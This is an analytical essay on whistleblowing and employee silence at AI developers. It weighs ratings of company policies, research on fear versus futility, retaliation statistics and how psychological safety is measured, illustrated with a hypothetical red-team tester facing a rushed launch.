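| Meta | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | Earlier survey answers |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The Institute counts an item as zero when it finds no information about it, so a low score can mean either a bad system or an undisclosed one.

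The difference between the top three scores is too small to mean much. OpenAI's score, for example, is based on two questionable judgements. The Institute gave the company 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy explicitly describes it. The Institute also gave full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, although those deadlines appear only on the misconduct track. With a 10 for anonymous communication and zeros for the two deadlines, OpenAI's score for handling *safety* concerns would be about 4.8, close to Meta's.

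AIWI compared OpenAI's new policy with the 13 recommendations it had made on the 2024 version. It found that the policy at least partly addressed 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical, and called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy from any leading AI developer. AIWI had discussed its recommendations with OpenAI's leadership, so it was partly grading a response to its own advice, though OpenAI said the revision was already under way. AIWI also credited the company with concrete deadlines without noting that they don't apply to safety concerns. The academic rating in which OpenAI lost marks for its speak-up culture was based on a different document, the company's safety framework.

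These ratings do pressure companies to put their policies in writing, and they record changes in the text. In late 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy contained no specific deadlines, and a few months later the policy included some. The ratings also reveal gaps that the companies share. In the 2026 index no company scored any points for measuring how well its channel works, having outsiders certify it, or watching for retaliation for at least a year after a case closes. One of those zeros looks harsh, since AIWI reported that Anthropic had committed to monitoring its system and to internal and external reviews. Anthropic had also informally shared some information about the use of its channel with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but had not published regular figures.

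Survey answers are weaker evidence than published policies. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all told the Future of Life Institute that the staff who handle whistleblowing reports can open investigations, even into senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. This was the most favourable of the survey's three options. The answer may be true of all four companies, but the Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

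Meta is the clearest case of a company with respectable policy scores and a poor record. The Future of Life Institute gave it 10 out of 10 both for prohibiting specific forms of retaliation and for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework, even though Meta was still developing its protocol for such reports. Meanwhile, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who had written a critical memoir. At Meta's request, an emergency arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces $50,000 for each breach. The Institute's reviewers called the policy scores reasonable but undermined by this and other attempts to suppress dissent. They gave Meta a D+ for governance and accountability, a grade that also covers company structure.

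The case is strong evidence about how Meta treats public critics but weaker evidence about its internal channels, since Wynn-Williams worked on public policy and the dispute is over a published book. An AI researcher at Meta might still see it as a warning, because few employees distinguish carefully between a company's hotline and its lawyers.

Public records of retaliation are also imperfect evidence. The Institute's record for Google includes the case of a sales employee who said the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager's misconduct, but an employment judge dismissed all her claims. The Institute listed no publicly known case of retaliation at Anthropic as of June 2026, which could mean that the company treats people who raise concerns well or that those it treated badly have kept quiet.

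## Fear and futility as reasons for silence

Suppose the tester has concluded that three days of red-teaming are too few but tells nobody. She may fear retaliation, which could mean dismissal or just colleagues leaving her out of meetings. Or she may hold a futility belief, expecting Thursday's launch to go ahead whatever she says. Many people have both reasons.

Fear and a sense of futility need different remedies. Protecting a tester from retaliation won't help if she thinks the launch date is fixed. If she expects to lose her job for writing an objection, it won't help that a committee would read it carefully.

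### A rule for when to speak

A simple model of her decision is that she speaks if

(chance that speaking changes something × value of the change) > (chance of retaliation × cost of the retaliation).

Suppose she values a postponed launch at 100 and retaliation at -80, in arbitrary units. These numbers and the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
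|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.10 × 80 = 8 | Silence |
| The company halves the chance of retaliation | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.05 × 80 = 4 | She speaks |
| Same protection, but she sees only a 2% chance of changing anything | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.05 × 80 = 4 | Silence |
| No extra protection, but a 10% chance of changing something | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.10 × 80 = 8 | She speaks |

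With the better protection, she speaks up only if she thinks the chance of having an effect is above 4%, compared with 8% without it. So a company with a strong rule against retaliation can still receive no reports because it has a reputation for never delaying a launch. Its managers might then conclude that staff need even more protection.

The rule leaves out the time and goodwill that any objection takes. It implies that an employee who feared nothing would raise every concern, however hopeless. Suppose writing up the objection in launch week takes time and goodwill that the tester values at 3. If she sees a 2% chance of changing anything, her expected benefit is 2, so she stays silent even if retaliation is impossible. Believing that an objection is futile can therefore silence someone who isn't afraid.

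A remedy for one problem can also make the other worse. Suppose an anonymous hotline halves the chance of retaliation, but decision-makers give less weight to objections from people they can't question in person, so the chance that an objection has an effect falls from 5% to 3%. The expected benefit of speaking up is then 3 and the expected harm from retaliation is 4, so the tester keeps quiet.

The rule uses the employee's own estimates of the chances, which may be wrong. If her company often changes its plans after an objection but never tells anyone, it can correct her belief by reporting those changes. If she is right that objections change nothing, urging staff to speak up would expose them to retaliation for no benefit, so the company would first have to change how it makes decisions.

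Her objection also adds little if she expects colleagues to object anyway, which may help explain why witnesses discourage each other.

Most people don't make this calculation, and some speak up even when it favors silence. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found moral motives in at least 26 of the 30 well-known whistleblowers it studied. One could fit such people into the rule by assuming they value the change more, but a rule that can be adjusted to fit any choice doesn't explain much. The rule is more useful for working out which remedy could help.

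### Where the two beliefs come from

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, argued that a whole workforce can come to believe that speaking up about problems is dangerous and not worth the effort. In their account this starts with managers, who dislike negative feedback and often assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions at the top and set up few ways for staff to pass criticism upwards. Staff notice, compare experiences and come to share the two beliefs. The paper was theoretical and contained no new data, but most later research uses the same pair of beliefs.

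Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin then interviewed 40 employees from several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Twelve of the 40 feared being labelled as negative, eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought that speaking up would be futile, and nine feared punishment.

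In that study, people mentioned futility slightly more often than fear of punishment, but they mentioned all fears combined far more often than futility. The milder fears also matter for the design of a channel, because a rule against retaliation doesn't protect people from getting a reputation for always complaining.

*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of how people acquire such expectations, starting with interviews of nearly 200 people at a large technology company. Many interviewees followed rules about speaking up that they had never tested, such as never embarrassing the boss in public, never going over the boss's head, and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. Others assumed that a boss would take any criticism of a project personally, or that speaking up would hurt their careers. People in many other organisations described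 the same rules in open-ended answers, and in the later surveys, people who held them more strongly stayed silent more often.

Any route the tester took would break at least one of these rules. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in launch reviews, where an objection could embarrass her manager in front of others. Going to the Compliance team would mean bypassing him. And her complaint that her team had too little time to test almost by definition lacks solid data. She might obey all three rules without ever considering how likely retaliation is. If so, a written promise of protection may not change the belief that keeps her silent.

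In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), Detert and Linda Treviño interviewed employees at a technology company and found that their sense of whether speaking up was safe and worthwhile also depended on leaders above their direct supervisor, some of whom they rarely dealt with. So the tester might have a manager who welcomes objections and still stay silent because of a remark by an executive three levels up. The study relied on what employees said influenced them, and people don't always know.

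In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021), Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan pooled earlier studies and found that speaking up was more strongly associated with a sense of having an impact, and silence with feeling unsafe.

### Which reason people give more often

In the largest surveys, futility tends to rank ahead of fear as a reason for silence. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees in 2010 for *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). In deciding whether they would report wrongdoing, employees cared more about whether their agency would act on the report than about how it would treat the person who made it. In the Ethics Resource Center's *National Business Ethics Survey* of 2007, more than half of the American employees who had seen misconduct and not reported it doubted that a report would lead to any correction, and just over a third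 feared retaliation.

A later survey of 4,600 employees supports the same conclusion. Posner writes in *Are Most Whistleblowers Just Rogue Employees Out For a Buck?* that 76% of those who felt they had influence at work reported misconduct, compared with 52% of the others. But influential employees are probably also harder to punish, so the gap may partly reflect fear.

These rankings may understate how much fear keeps employees of AI companies silent. Some respondents probably named futility when fear weighed more, because it is less embarrassing to call a report pointless than to admit being afraid. Federal employees also have much stronger job protection than at-will employees at a private AI company, so it is easier for them to worry mainly about whether a report will lead to action.

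Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act on a report look about equally common among people who did speak up. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and searched interviews and news reports for anything that had discouraged each person. Fear of retaliation had weighed on 13 people and not on 5, while the sources were unclear for 12. Doubt that anyone would act had weighed on 12 and not on 5, with 13 unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 72% had feared retaliation and 71% had doubted that anyone would act. Expected social consequences, such as losing friends at work, had weighed on 14 of the 30.

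Beri and Baker's sample consists of famous cases in which the whistleblower got through, so it includes nobody whom fear or futility stopped. They took notes on the whistleblowers' colleagues who had kept quiet, but found the information too sparse to publish. Their figures show that people often speak despite both worries, but can't show which worry silences more people.

### How often retaliation follows

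Estimates of how often people suffer for speaking up range from about a third to well over half. In the 2010 federal survey, roughly one in three employees who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or been threatened with them. Bloomberg Law's *Government Whistleblower and Compliance Programs Share Same Goals* cites a 2023 study by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, the Ethics Resource Center's successor, in which almost half of the employees worldwide who had reported misconduct internally said they had experienced retaliation. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their cases, with harassment the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%).

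The higher numbers probably overstate the tester's risk. Whistleblowers whom a company treated badly are more likely to become famous, and most of the wrongdoing in these cases was more serious than a shortened test. Survey figures also change more than workplaces can. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's rate for American employees was 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020, and much of the increase probably came from how it asked the question and whom it asked. All the surveys measure what employees perceived, and someone who reports a manager and then gets a poor review can't always know whether the two are connected.

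Under the decision rule, the severity of retaliation matters as much as its frequency. Suppose a company never fires anyone for objecting, but the tester expects a 30% chance that her manager will quietly leave her off the next interesting project, which she would count as a loss of 20. Her expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6, which still outweighs a benefit of 5. Staff would stay silent even though the company could truthfully claim that it had never fired anyone for raising a concern.

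### Are internal reporters at greater risk?

AIWI has warned AI staff that raising concerns internally "may actually increase" their risk, citing research in which internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases.

In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues collected court and agency decisions from 2010 to 2018 under the Dodd-Frank Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, two American laws that protect people who report financial misconduct at companies. In 102 cases the record made clear how the employee had reported. The alleged retaliation was for internal reports only in 91% of these cases, for reports to the government only in 5%, and for both in 4%. The record showed a finding of illegal retaliation in 19 cases, and 18 of those (95%) concerned internal reports. AIWI has used the same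 percentage for cases documented by the SEC.

These shares don't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people report internally. Suppose 1,000 employees report misconduct, 980 of them only inside the company and 20 outside it. If 10% of each group suffer retaliation, internal reporters make up 98 of the 100 victims, even though both groups face the same risk.

In the survey that Posner describes, only 2% of employees reported misconduct externally, but people who did so make up 9% of Kohn's cases. Taken at face value, this would mean that *external* reporting was the riskier route.

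That conclusion would be just as premature. The 2% may leave out people who reported both inside and outside. If 20% of all reporters had gone outside at some point, the same arithmetic would make internal-only reporters about two and a half times as likely as the others to appear in Kohn's cases. The 91% is compatible with either answer, and choosing between them requires knowing how many people used each route and came to no harm.

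The two routes are also hard to separate, because the same people often use both. Orr, writing for the National Whistleblower Center, reports that 89.7% of employees who had sued under the False Claims Act since 2007 had first reported internally. This law lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports were internal, but at least 83% of the last reports were external. An employer who retaliates quickly will do so after the first report. If a company fires someone the week after she complains to her manager, she will be recorded as an internal reporter, even if she had planned to go to the regulator next.

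Court decisions are also a selective sample, because they leave out people who settled, gave up or never found a lawyer, and people whose company thanked them and fixed the problem.

The figure supports Kohn and colleagues' main argument, that Congress should extend Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report only internally. If nine in ten employees who bring retaliation cases reported only internally, a law that excludes them fails to protect most of the people who need it, whichever route is riskier. Kohn has an interest in the reform, since he represents whistleblowers and chairs the National Whistleblower Center, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. The study doesn't give the chance of retaliation for each route, which staff need to know when deciding where to take a concern.

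### What is known about AI staff

The evidence on AI companies is much thinner. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes original research in this area as scarce. The existing studies are mostly interviews and surveys of people who chose to take part.

AIWI has interviewed current and former staff of leading AI developers and published a few of their remarks. One person expected official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another didn't know the company's procedures well and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". This second person is afraid even before having a concern to report, because asking where the hotline is might look like a sign of trouble. AIWI also says that staff suspect reports would be ineffective, but it doesn't say how many people expressed this doubt or a fear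 of consequences.

Koch gave interim results from an AIWI survey in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. 55% of respondents didn't know about a whistleblowing policy that their company said it had. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it, which is a belief about the futility of going to regulators, not employers.

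Koch quoted these percentages without the number of respondents. AIWI had sent the survey links through its own network, with a separate link for each company, and later added a public call. People who know a whistleblower charity, or who are willing to answer its questions, have probably thought more about speaking up than their colleagues. If so, awareness of the policies among all staff could be lower than the survey suggests. The survey could also understate trust, because people who are already unhappy with their employer have more reason to respond.

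The answers also show that fear and futility are not the only reasons for silence. People may keep quiet because they don't know a channel exists or can't tell whether a result is alarming. One respondent, in Koch's paraphrase, worried about turning minor issues into major crises. Better protection or a more responsive committee would not help that person much, but a knowledgeable colleague to ask in confidence might.

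AIWI has since developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers which concerns they could raise, what stops them and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. To keep out impostors without asking for names, AIWI includes questions about the industry that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI promises a report but has not yet posted results on its survey page. Even if many employees respond, the survey will miss former employees, many of whom left because of a concern, and staff of the outside firms that test models. Koch has said it is unclear whether those testers may use the developers' internal channels.

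*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes Alessia Vlasceanu's in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could readily name problems with their systems, such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they would have liked to add but couldn't. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and attributes it to deadlines, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed. She says that raising concerns in these workplaces "costs you professionally".

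Engineers who lack the authority to fix a problem have reason to believe that raising it is futile, and those who suffer for raising one have reason to be afraid. The university's announcement doesn't include the number of interviews, and engineers at a bank may face quite different pressures from a red-teamer at OpenAI. The researchers plan a larger survey.

David Widder, Derrick Zhen and colleagues reported a similar result earlier, in *It's About Power* (2023). They collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and interviewed 21 people who worked in software on five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Many participants said that insecure jobs and their organisations' incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve a concern. The study predates most internal channels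 at AI developers, and few of its participants worked on the kind of model that worries the tester.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers surveyed by the marketing agency Movchan had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The 82% figure doesn't show how fear compares with futility, because the question already included fear as the reason. Someone who had kept quiet because objecting seemed pointless could only deny having stayed silent or agree to a reason that wasn't theirs. The figure also includes capability and accuracy concerns, which can be as minor as an exaggerated claim on a slide.

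The answer about equity is still plausible, because AI staff can have an unusually large amount to lose. AIWI reports that the equity Kokotajlo put at risk made up 85% of his family's net worth. He wasn't using an internal channel, but a colleague who heard about this might still raise her estimate of the loss from retaliation from 80 to 400. Even a 2% chance of retaliation would then mean an expected loss of 8, which is more than a benefit of 5.

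Staff must also guess how likely the company is to identify them. In a February 2026 case that AIWI collected from press reports, OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and documents, to work out who could have leaked information to journalists. Tracing press leaks is different from tracing hotline reports, and a company has legitimate reasons to do it, but an employee considering an anonymous report might still wonder whether the company would trace that too. Staff also find it hard to tell why a colleague was dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues argue that it is nearly impossible to prove that OpenAI fired its safety executive in retaliation, which the company denies, and that this difficulty is itself a message to the remaining staff.

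Some staff keep quiet to preserve their influence, which is not quite the same as fear or futility. In 2024 the company Gladstone AI wrote a report for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), one of the report's authors said that many of those who shared concerns were weighing the likelihood that they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public. Staying quiet can be reasonable if a more important decision is coming and they will speak up then, but the same reasoning applies to every later decision, so they may never speak up.

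Some employees have spoken out, however. According to Fortune (2026), growing concern among researchers led to a July letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their own companies.

Signing a letter like that is safer than objecting alone and more likely to have an effect, because a company can hardly punish 1,300 people and can't ignore them as easily as it can ignore one. But a mass letter can only express worries that many people already share. If only three people know that the team had three days for its tests, a mass letter can't protect them, and each of them still has to decide whether to object before Thursday.

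## Psychological safety and its measurement

Researchers usually measure the tester's fear of speaking up as *psychological safety*. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defined it as a team's shared belief that it is safe for interpersonal risk taking. An interpersonal risk is anything that could lower someone's standing with colleagues, such as admitting a mistake, asking for help or objecting that a test was too short.

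AI developers have a reason to measure psychological safety, since the EU's Code of Practice favours anonymous staff surveys. A company with a high score might cite it as evidence that its internal channels work, but the score alone can't support that claim.

### Trust, comfort and protection

Edmondson treats trust as the expectation that other people's actions will be favourable to one's own interests. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, distinguish trust from psychological safety by who gives whom the benefit of the doubt. A tester who trusts her manager gives it to him. If she feels psychologically safe, she expects to receive it when she takes a risk. She may trust his judgement about launches and still expect him to think less of her for objecting to one.

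Psychological safety is different from comfort. Edmondson warns that it doesn't mean careless permissiveness or constant good cheer, and that close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree. Red team members who have become friends may find it especially hard to hear that their tests weren't good enough.

Psychological safety differs from job security and legal protection, which limit what an employer can do to someone. A civil servant who is almost impossible to dismiss may still have colleagues who sneer at every question, while an engineer who could be fired tomorrow may work in a team that thanks her for objections. California's SB 53 might let a tester sue if her company punished her for a report the law covers, but it can't stop her colleagues from sighing when she raises a concern. A psychologically safe team also can't protect her from an executive outside it.

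### Edmondson's scale

Edmondson's scale has seven statements that people rate from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). One is that members can bring up difficult problems. Two others are that mistakes often count against the person who made them and that it is hard to ask teammates for help. Agreeing with either of these should lower the score, so the researcher reverses those answers, turning a 2 into a 6. The score is the average of all seven answers. All the statements are about the team, and none covers whether anyone acts on the problems that members bring up.

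She tested the scale at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, where 427 members of 51 teams in sales, production, management, product development and other areas completed it. Teams that scored higher on psychological safety also reported more "learning behaviour", such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. The correlation was 0.80, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

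Team members rated both their psychological safety and their learning behaviour, so some of the 0.80 correlation may reflect how positively they felt about their team. Edmondson therefore also asked two or three managers who received each team's work to rate the team's learning behaviour. The correlation between members' psychological safety and these managers' ratings was 0.60, which is harder to attribute to members' feelings about their team.

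Three of the teams produced brochures for the company's dealers, and outside managers thought they received roughly equal support. Their psychological safety scores were 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the lowest-scoring team complained that the leader didn't want to know when things were going badly.

The study covered one company at one point in time, so it can't show that psychological safety causes learning behaviour. Edmondson suggested that each could influence the other. A team member who admits an error and suffers nothing for it will probably feel safer next time.

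### The hospital study

Edmondson had earlier studied drug errors in hospital units. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary on a website for practitioners, she expected units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer errors. Across eight units, she instead found higher detected error rates where staff gave their nurse manager and their unit better ratings.

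Her explanation was that the detected rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. A nurse on one team told her that nobody was ever afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake. A nurse on another team at the same hospital said people who made mistakes got "put on trial".

Differences in reporting could reverse a ranking. If one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 20%, the first logs 16 errors and the second logs 6, so the safer unit looks almost three times as dangerous. Eight units are too few to settle the matter, and the better-led units may have made more errors, but the interviews support her interpretation. If the tester's company appointed a more approachable head of red-teaming and reports of failed tests doubled, executives could easily think the model had gotten worse when staff were just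 reporting more of its failures.

### From individual answers to a team score

An average score describes a team only if its members roughly agree. Suppose ten members of a 12-person red team score 6 and the other two score 2. The team's average is 5.3, which looks healthy, but the two low scorers may be the only members who have ever objected to a launch.

Edmondson measured how much teammates agreed using the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between teams. It is near 0 if teammates are no more alike than people on different teams, and 1 if teammates agree perfectly but teams differ. It was 0.39 for psychological safety and 0.03 for internal motivation to do one's job well, so differences between teams accounted for a good deal of the variation in safety and almost none of the variation in motivation. But about three fifths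 of the variation in safety was within teams, so the spread of answers in a team matters as well as its average.

A company-wide average can hide low psychological safety in a small team. For example, if a company's 12-person safety team averages 3.1 and its 300 other staff average 5.8, the company's average is (12 × 3.1 + 300 × 5.8) / 312 = 5.7. That is only 0.1 lower than if the safety team had felt as safe as everyone else.

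The average can even rise while the safety team gets worse:

| Group | Staff | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 12 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Everyone else | 300 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Whole company | 312 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

The company could truthfully announce that psychological safety had improved overall, even though the score had fallen by a full point among the people most likely to notice a dangerous model.

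Publishing scores by team would show how the safety team scored, but in a team of three it might also reveal who gave which answer. If the company combines small teams' scores into department scores to protect anonymity, the safety team's score may be hidden. Some teams may not answer at all. Two of the 53 teams that Edmondson surveyed returned no questionnaires and said they were too busy. A red team with three days to test a model could be too busy to respond as well.

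Scores may also change quickly. Frazier and colleagues cite a study in which people's psychological safety scores correlated at only 0.27 with their scores from six weeks earlier. If that is typical, a survey in March would be a poor guide to how safe a tester feels in the week of a June launch.

### What the pooled studies found

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies to get a more reliable estimate than any one of them could give. Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. These are some of their correlations between an individual's psychological safety and other measures, after correcting for unreliable questionnaires:

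| Measure | Samples | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 15 | 4,648 | 0.62 |
| Information sharing | 19 | 3,427 | 0.52 |
| Task performance | 18 | 4,061 | 0.43 |
| Voice | 8 | 4,758 | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 10 | 4,567 | 0.13 |

Voice matters most for an internal channel, but its correlation with psychological safety is one of the weaker ones, at 0.31. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of people with above-average psychological safety also speak up more than average, compared with about 40% of the rest. That is a real difference, but a manager who used an employee's safety score to guess whether they speak up a lot would often be wrong.

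Even these correlations may be too high. Only 13% of those in the meta-analysis came from studies in which different people rated the two variables. On average, correlations were 27% higher when the same people rated both variables at the same time than when the data came from different sources at different times. The correlation with task performance was 0.40 when someone judged the performance and 0.07 when researchers measured it objectively, such as by course results. It was also much higher in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19), perhaps because journals are more likely to publish striking results.

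A correlation between two self-reports helps predict one answer from the other, but it can't show that raising psychological safety would make staff speak up more. Speaking up may instead increase psychological safety, as Edmondson suggested, or a good manager may cause both. Someone in a cheerful mood may also rate everything highly.

Studies that follow people over time or use outside ratings are more useful than another large survey that does neither. Frazier and colleagues found that the relationships between psychological safety and other variables were weaker in the first two kinds of study but mostly still moderate, so the usual surveys probably exaggerate a real effect.

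### Voice and silence as separate behaviours

Sherf and colleagues found that how much employees speak up is a poor guide to how much they withhold. They linked speaking up to employees' sense that they have an impact, and silence to feeling unsafe.

On a single issue, voice and silence are opposites, because a tester either raises her concern or withholds it. Over several months, though, she can do plenty of both. She might report a faulty script, mislabelled data and a broken dashboard, all of which her manager is glad to hear about, but never mention that three days is too little time for red-teaming.

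Sherf and colleagues base their theory on two motivational systems from personality research, one that responds to the prospect of success and moves people towards things they want, and another that responds to threats and moves them away from harm. Voice is an attempt to achieve something, so it should depend mainly on *perceived impact*, the sense that speaking up will make a difference. Silence is a way to avoid harm, so it should depend mainly on psychological safety. Warning about a danger still belongs to the first system, since the person accepts a risk to protect others.

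In a meta-analysis of 162 papers, the correlation between voice (speaking up) and silence (holding back) was −0.15, whereas perfect opposites would have a correlation of −1. How often an employee speaks up is therefore a very weak predictor of how much that employee holds back.

Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the paper, gives the share of the explained variation that each belief accounted for:

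| Behaviour | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

These percentages are shares of the explained differences in silence between people, so the 85% doesn't mean that fear causes 85% of silence. If all the predictors together explained 20% of the differences, psychological safety would account for 17% of them, and 80% would remain unexplained.

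The evidence on silence also came from fewer people, about 12,500 respondents compared with more than 50,000 for voice. But *When Is Silence Golden?* (2022), a later meta-analysis of 168 samples and 63,134 employees, found a similar division. Psychological safety accounted for much of the explained variation in silence, while autonomy (the freedom to decide how to do one's work) accounted for much of it in voice. Autonomy differs from perceived impact, but both belong to the system that moves people towards goals.

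Sherf and colleagues then surveyed the same people repeatedly over six months. Perceived impact and psychological safety predicted how much people later spoke up and how much they held back, but speaking up and holding back didn't predict later changes in either belief. This makes it less likely that the beliefs merely result from the behaviour, though a third factor, such as a new manager, could still influence both. The result also seems to conflict with Edmondson's suggestion that people feel safer after taking a risk without being punished, but six months may have been too short to detect that effect, particularly if people took few serious risks.

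Silence also had a much stronger relationship with burnout than voice did. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies and 34,975 people, likewise found more burnout among those who stayed silent more and spoke up less. Exhausted people may stop objecting, or keeping concerns to themselves may exhaust them. Either way, a company that counts only the concerns it receives may miss the employees who are most burned out.

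### A safe team beside a dead channel

Suppose the tester's red team scores 6.2 on Edmondson's scale. At lunch everyone, including their manager, agrees that three days is absurd, but nobody writes to the safety committee because it has never moved a launch date. The score is accurate, since nobody on the team fears the others. But an executive who saw the high score beside an empty log might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to report.

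A company can also have a busy hotline and a low psychological safety score. If it fixes problems quickly but treats people who embarrass executives harshly, staff might report small complaints through the hotline but hold back serious ones. The low score would then be a better warning than the number of reports.

Both examples extend the findings of Sherf and colleagues, who compared general patterns of behaviour and did not study safety channels. Their results can't predict whether fear or a belief that speaking up is futile would decide what the tester does about Thursday's launch. The results do show that a survey of psychological safety leaves out the belief most closely related to speaking up. A developer that wants to know whether its channel works would also have to ask staff whether speaking up changes anything and whether they have recently kept a concern to themselves.

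Edmondson also measured *team efficacy*, the members' confidence that their team could achieve its goals, which differs from perceived impact. A red team can be sure that it tests models well and also sure that nobody will read the results. Team efficacy added little to psychological safety in explaining the learning behaviour that members reported, but this is weak evidence about whether perceived impact matters.

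### Objections to the measure

The scale measures psychological safety within a team, but people above the team usually make launch decisions. At the furniture company, Edmondson interviewed a product development team whose members were reluctant to question their assignment because they worried that management would reprimand them. A red team in a similar position could score well and still be afraid to raise concerns at the launch meeting.

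Problems higher up can also affect the team. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* reports that managers who lack the authority to act on ideas often avoid asking for them, because asking creates an expectation that they will act.

Psychological safety scores reflect some decisions made above the team. At the furniture company, they had a correlation of 0.70 with how well the organisation supported a team, for example with information and expert help. A red team that never gets enough time might therefore score lower. But one production team felt safe even though managers kept taking its members away, leaving two or three people to do the work of six.

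A company could also reword the statements to refer to the launch meeting or the company's leaders. That seems sensible, but the company would need to check again that people who attend the same meeting give similar answers. If their answers differ widely, the average would not describe a shared experience of the meeting.

Staff may also answer favourably because they doubt the survey is anonymous. Edmondson had most teams seal their questionnaires in envelopes and coded the answers by team, with no individual identifiers. A survey run on an AI developer's own software requires more trust from staff, particularly if they believe the developer has searched internal messages to find a leaker.

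This bias is worst where people are most afraid. If four members of the safety team of 12 that averages 3.1 were nervous enough to give answers averaging 6, the team's score would rise to 4.1, and it would rise further if more members were frightened. A low score is therefore fairly strong evidence of a problem, but a high score could come from either a safe team or a frightened one. A survey that protects respondents better would reduce this ambiguity.

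In *The limits of psychological safety*, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) argue that a team can have too much psychological safety. In five studies, they found that moderate levels went with better performance of people's assigned duties, while high levels went with declining performance. Holding the group accountable for results could soften the decline. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, gave the example of nurses, who should follow the standard protocol for giving medicine every time rather than try something different. He also told Fortune (2023) that a culture with "no bad ideas" might lead people to think that poor work has no consequences.

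Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety* objects that the paper treats complex work such as nursing as routine and draws its conclusions from very small downturns in sparse data. The site's longer critique, *Nonlinear PS & Performance*, accuses the researchers of confusing psychological safety with low standards and avoiding conflict. The site exists to promote psychological safety, but its complaint about sparse data is serious because few teams score high enough to show what happens at the top of the scale.

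A study of 545 New York City public schools suggests that accountability matters, whoever is right about the decline. According to Psych Safety's *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?*, schools with higher psychological safety alone were less likely to meet their federal performance targets. Schools with relatively low psychological safety and high accountability did best over time, although even the "low" schools did not score low in absolute terms. The researchers suggest that without accountability, people speak freely about matters that don't improve the work.

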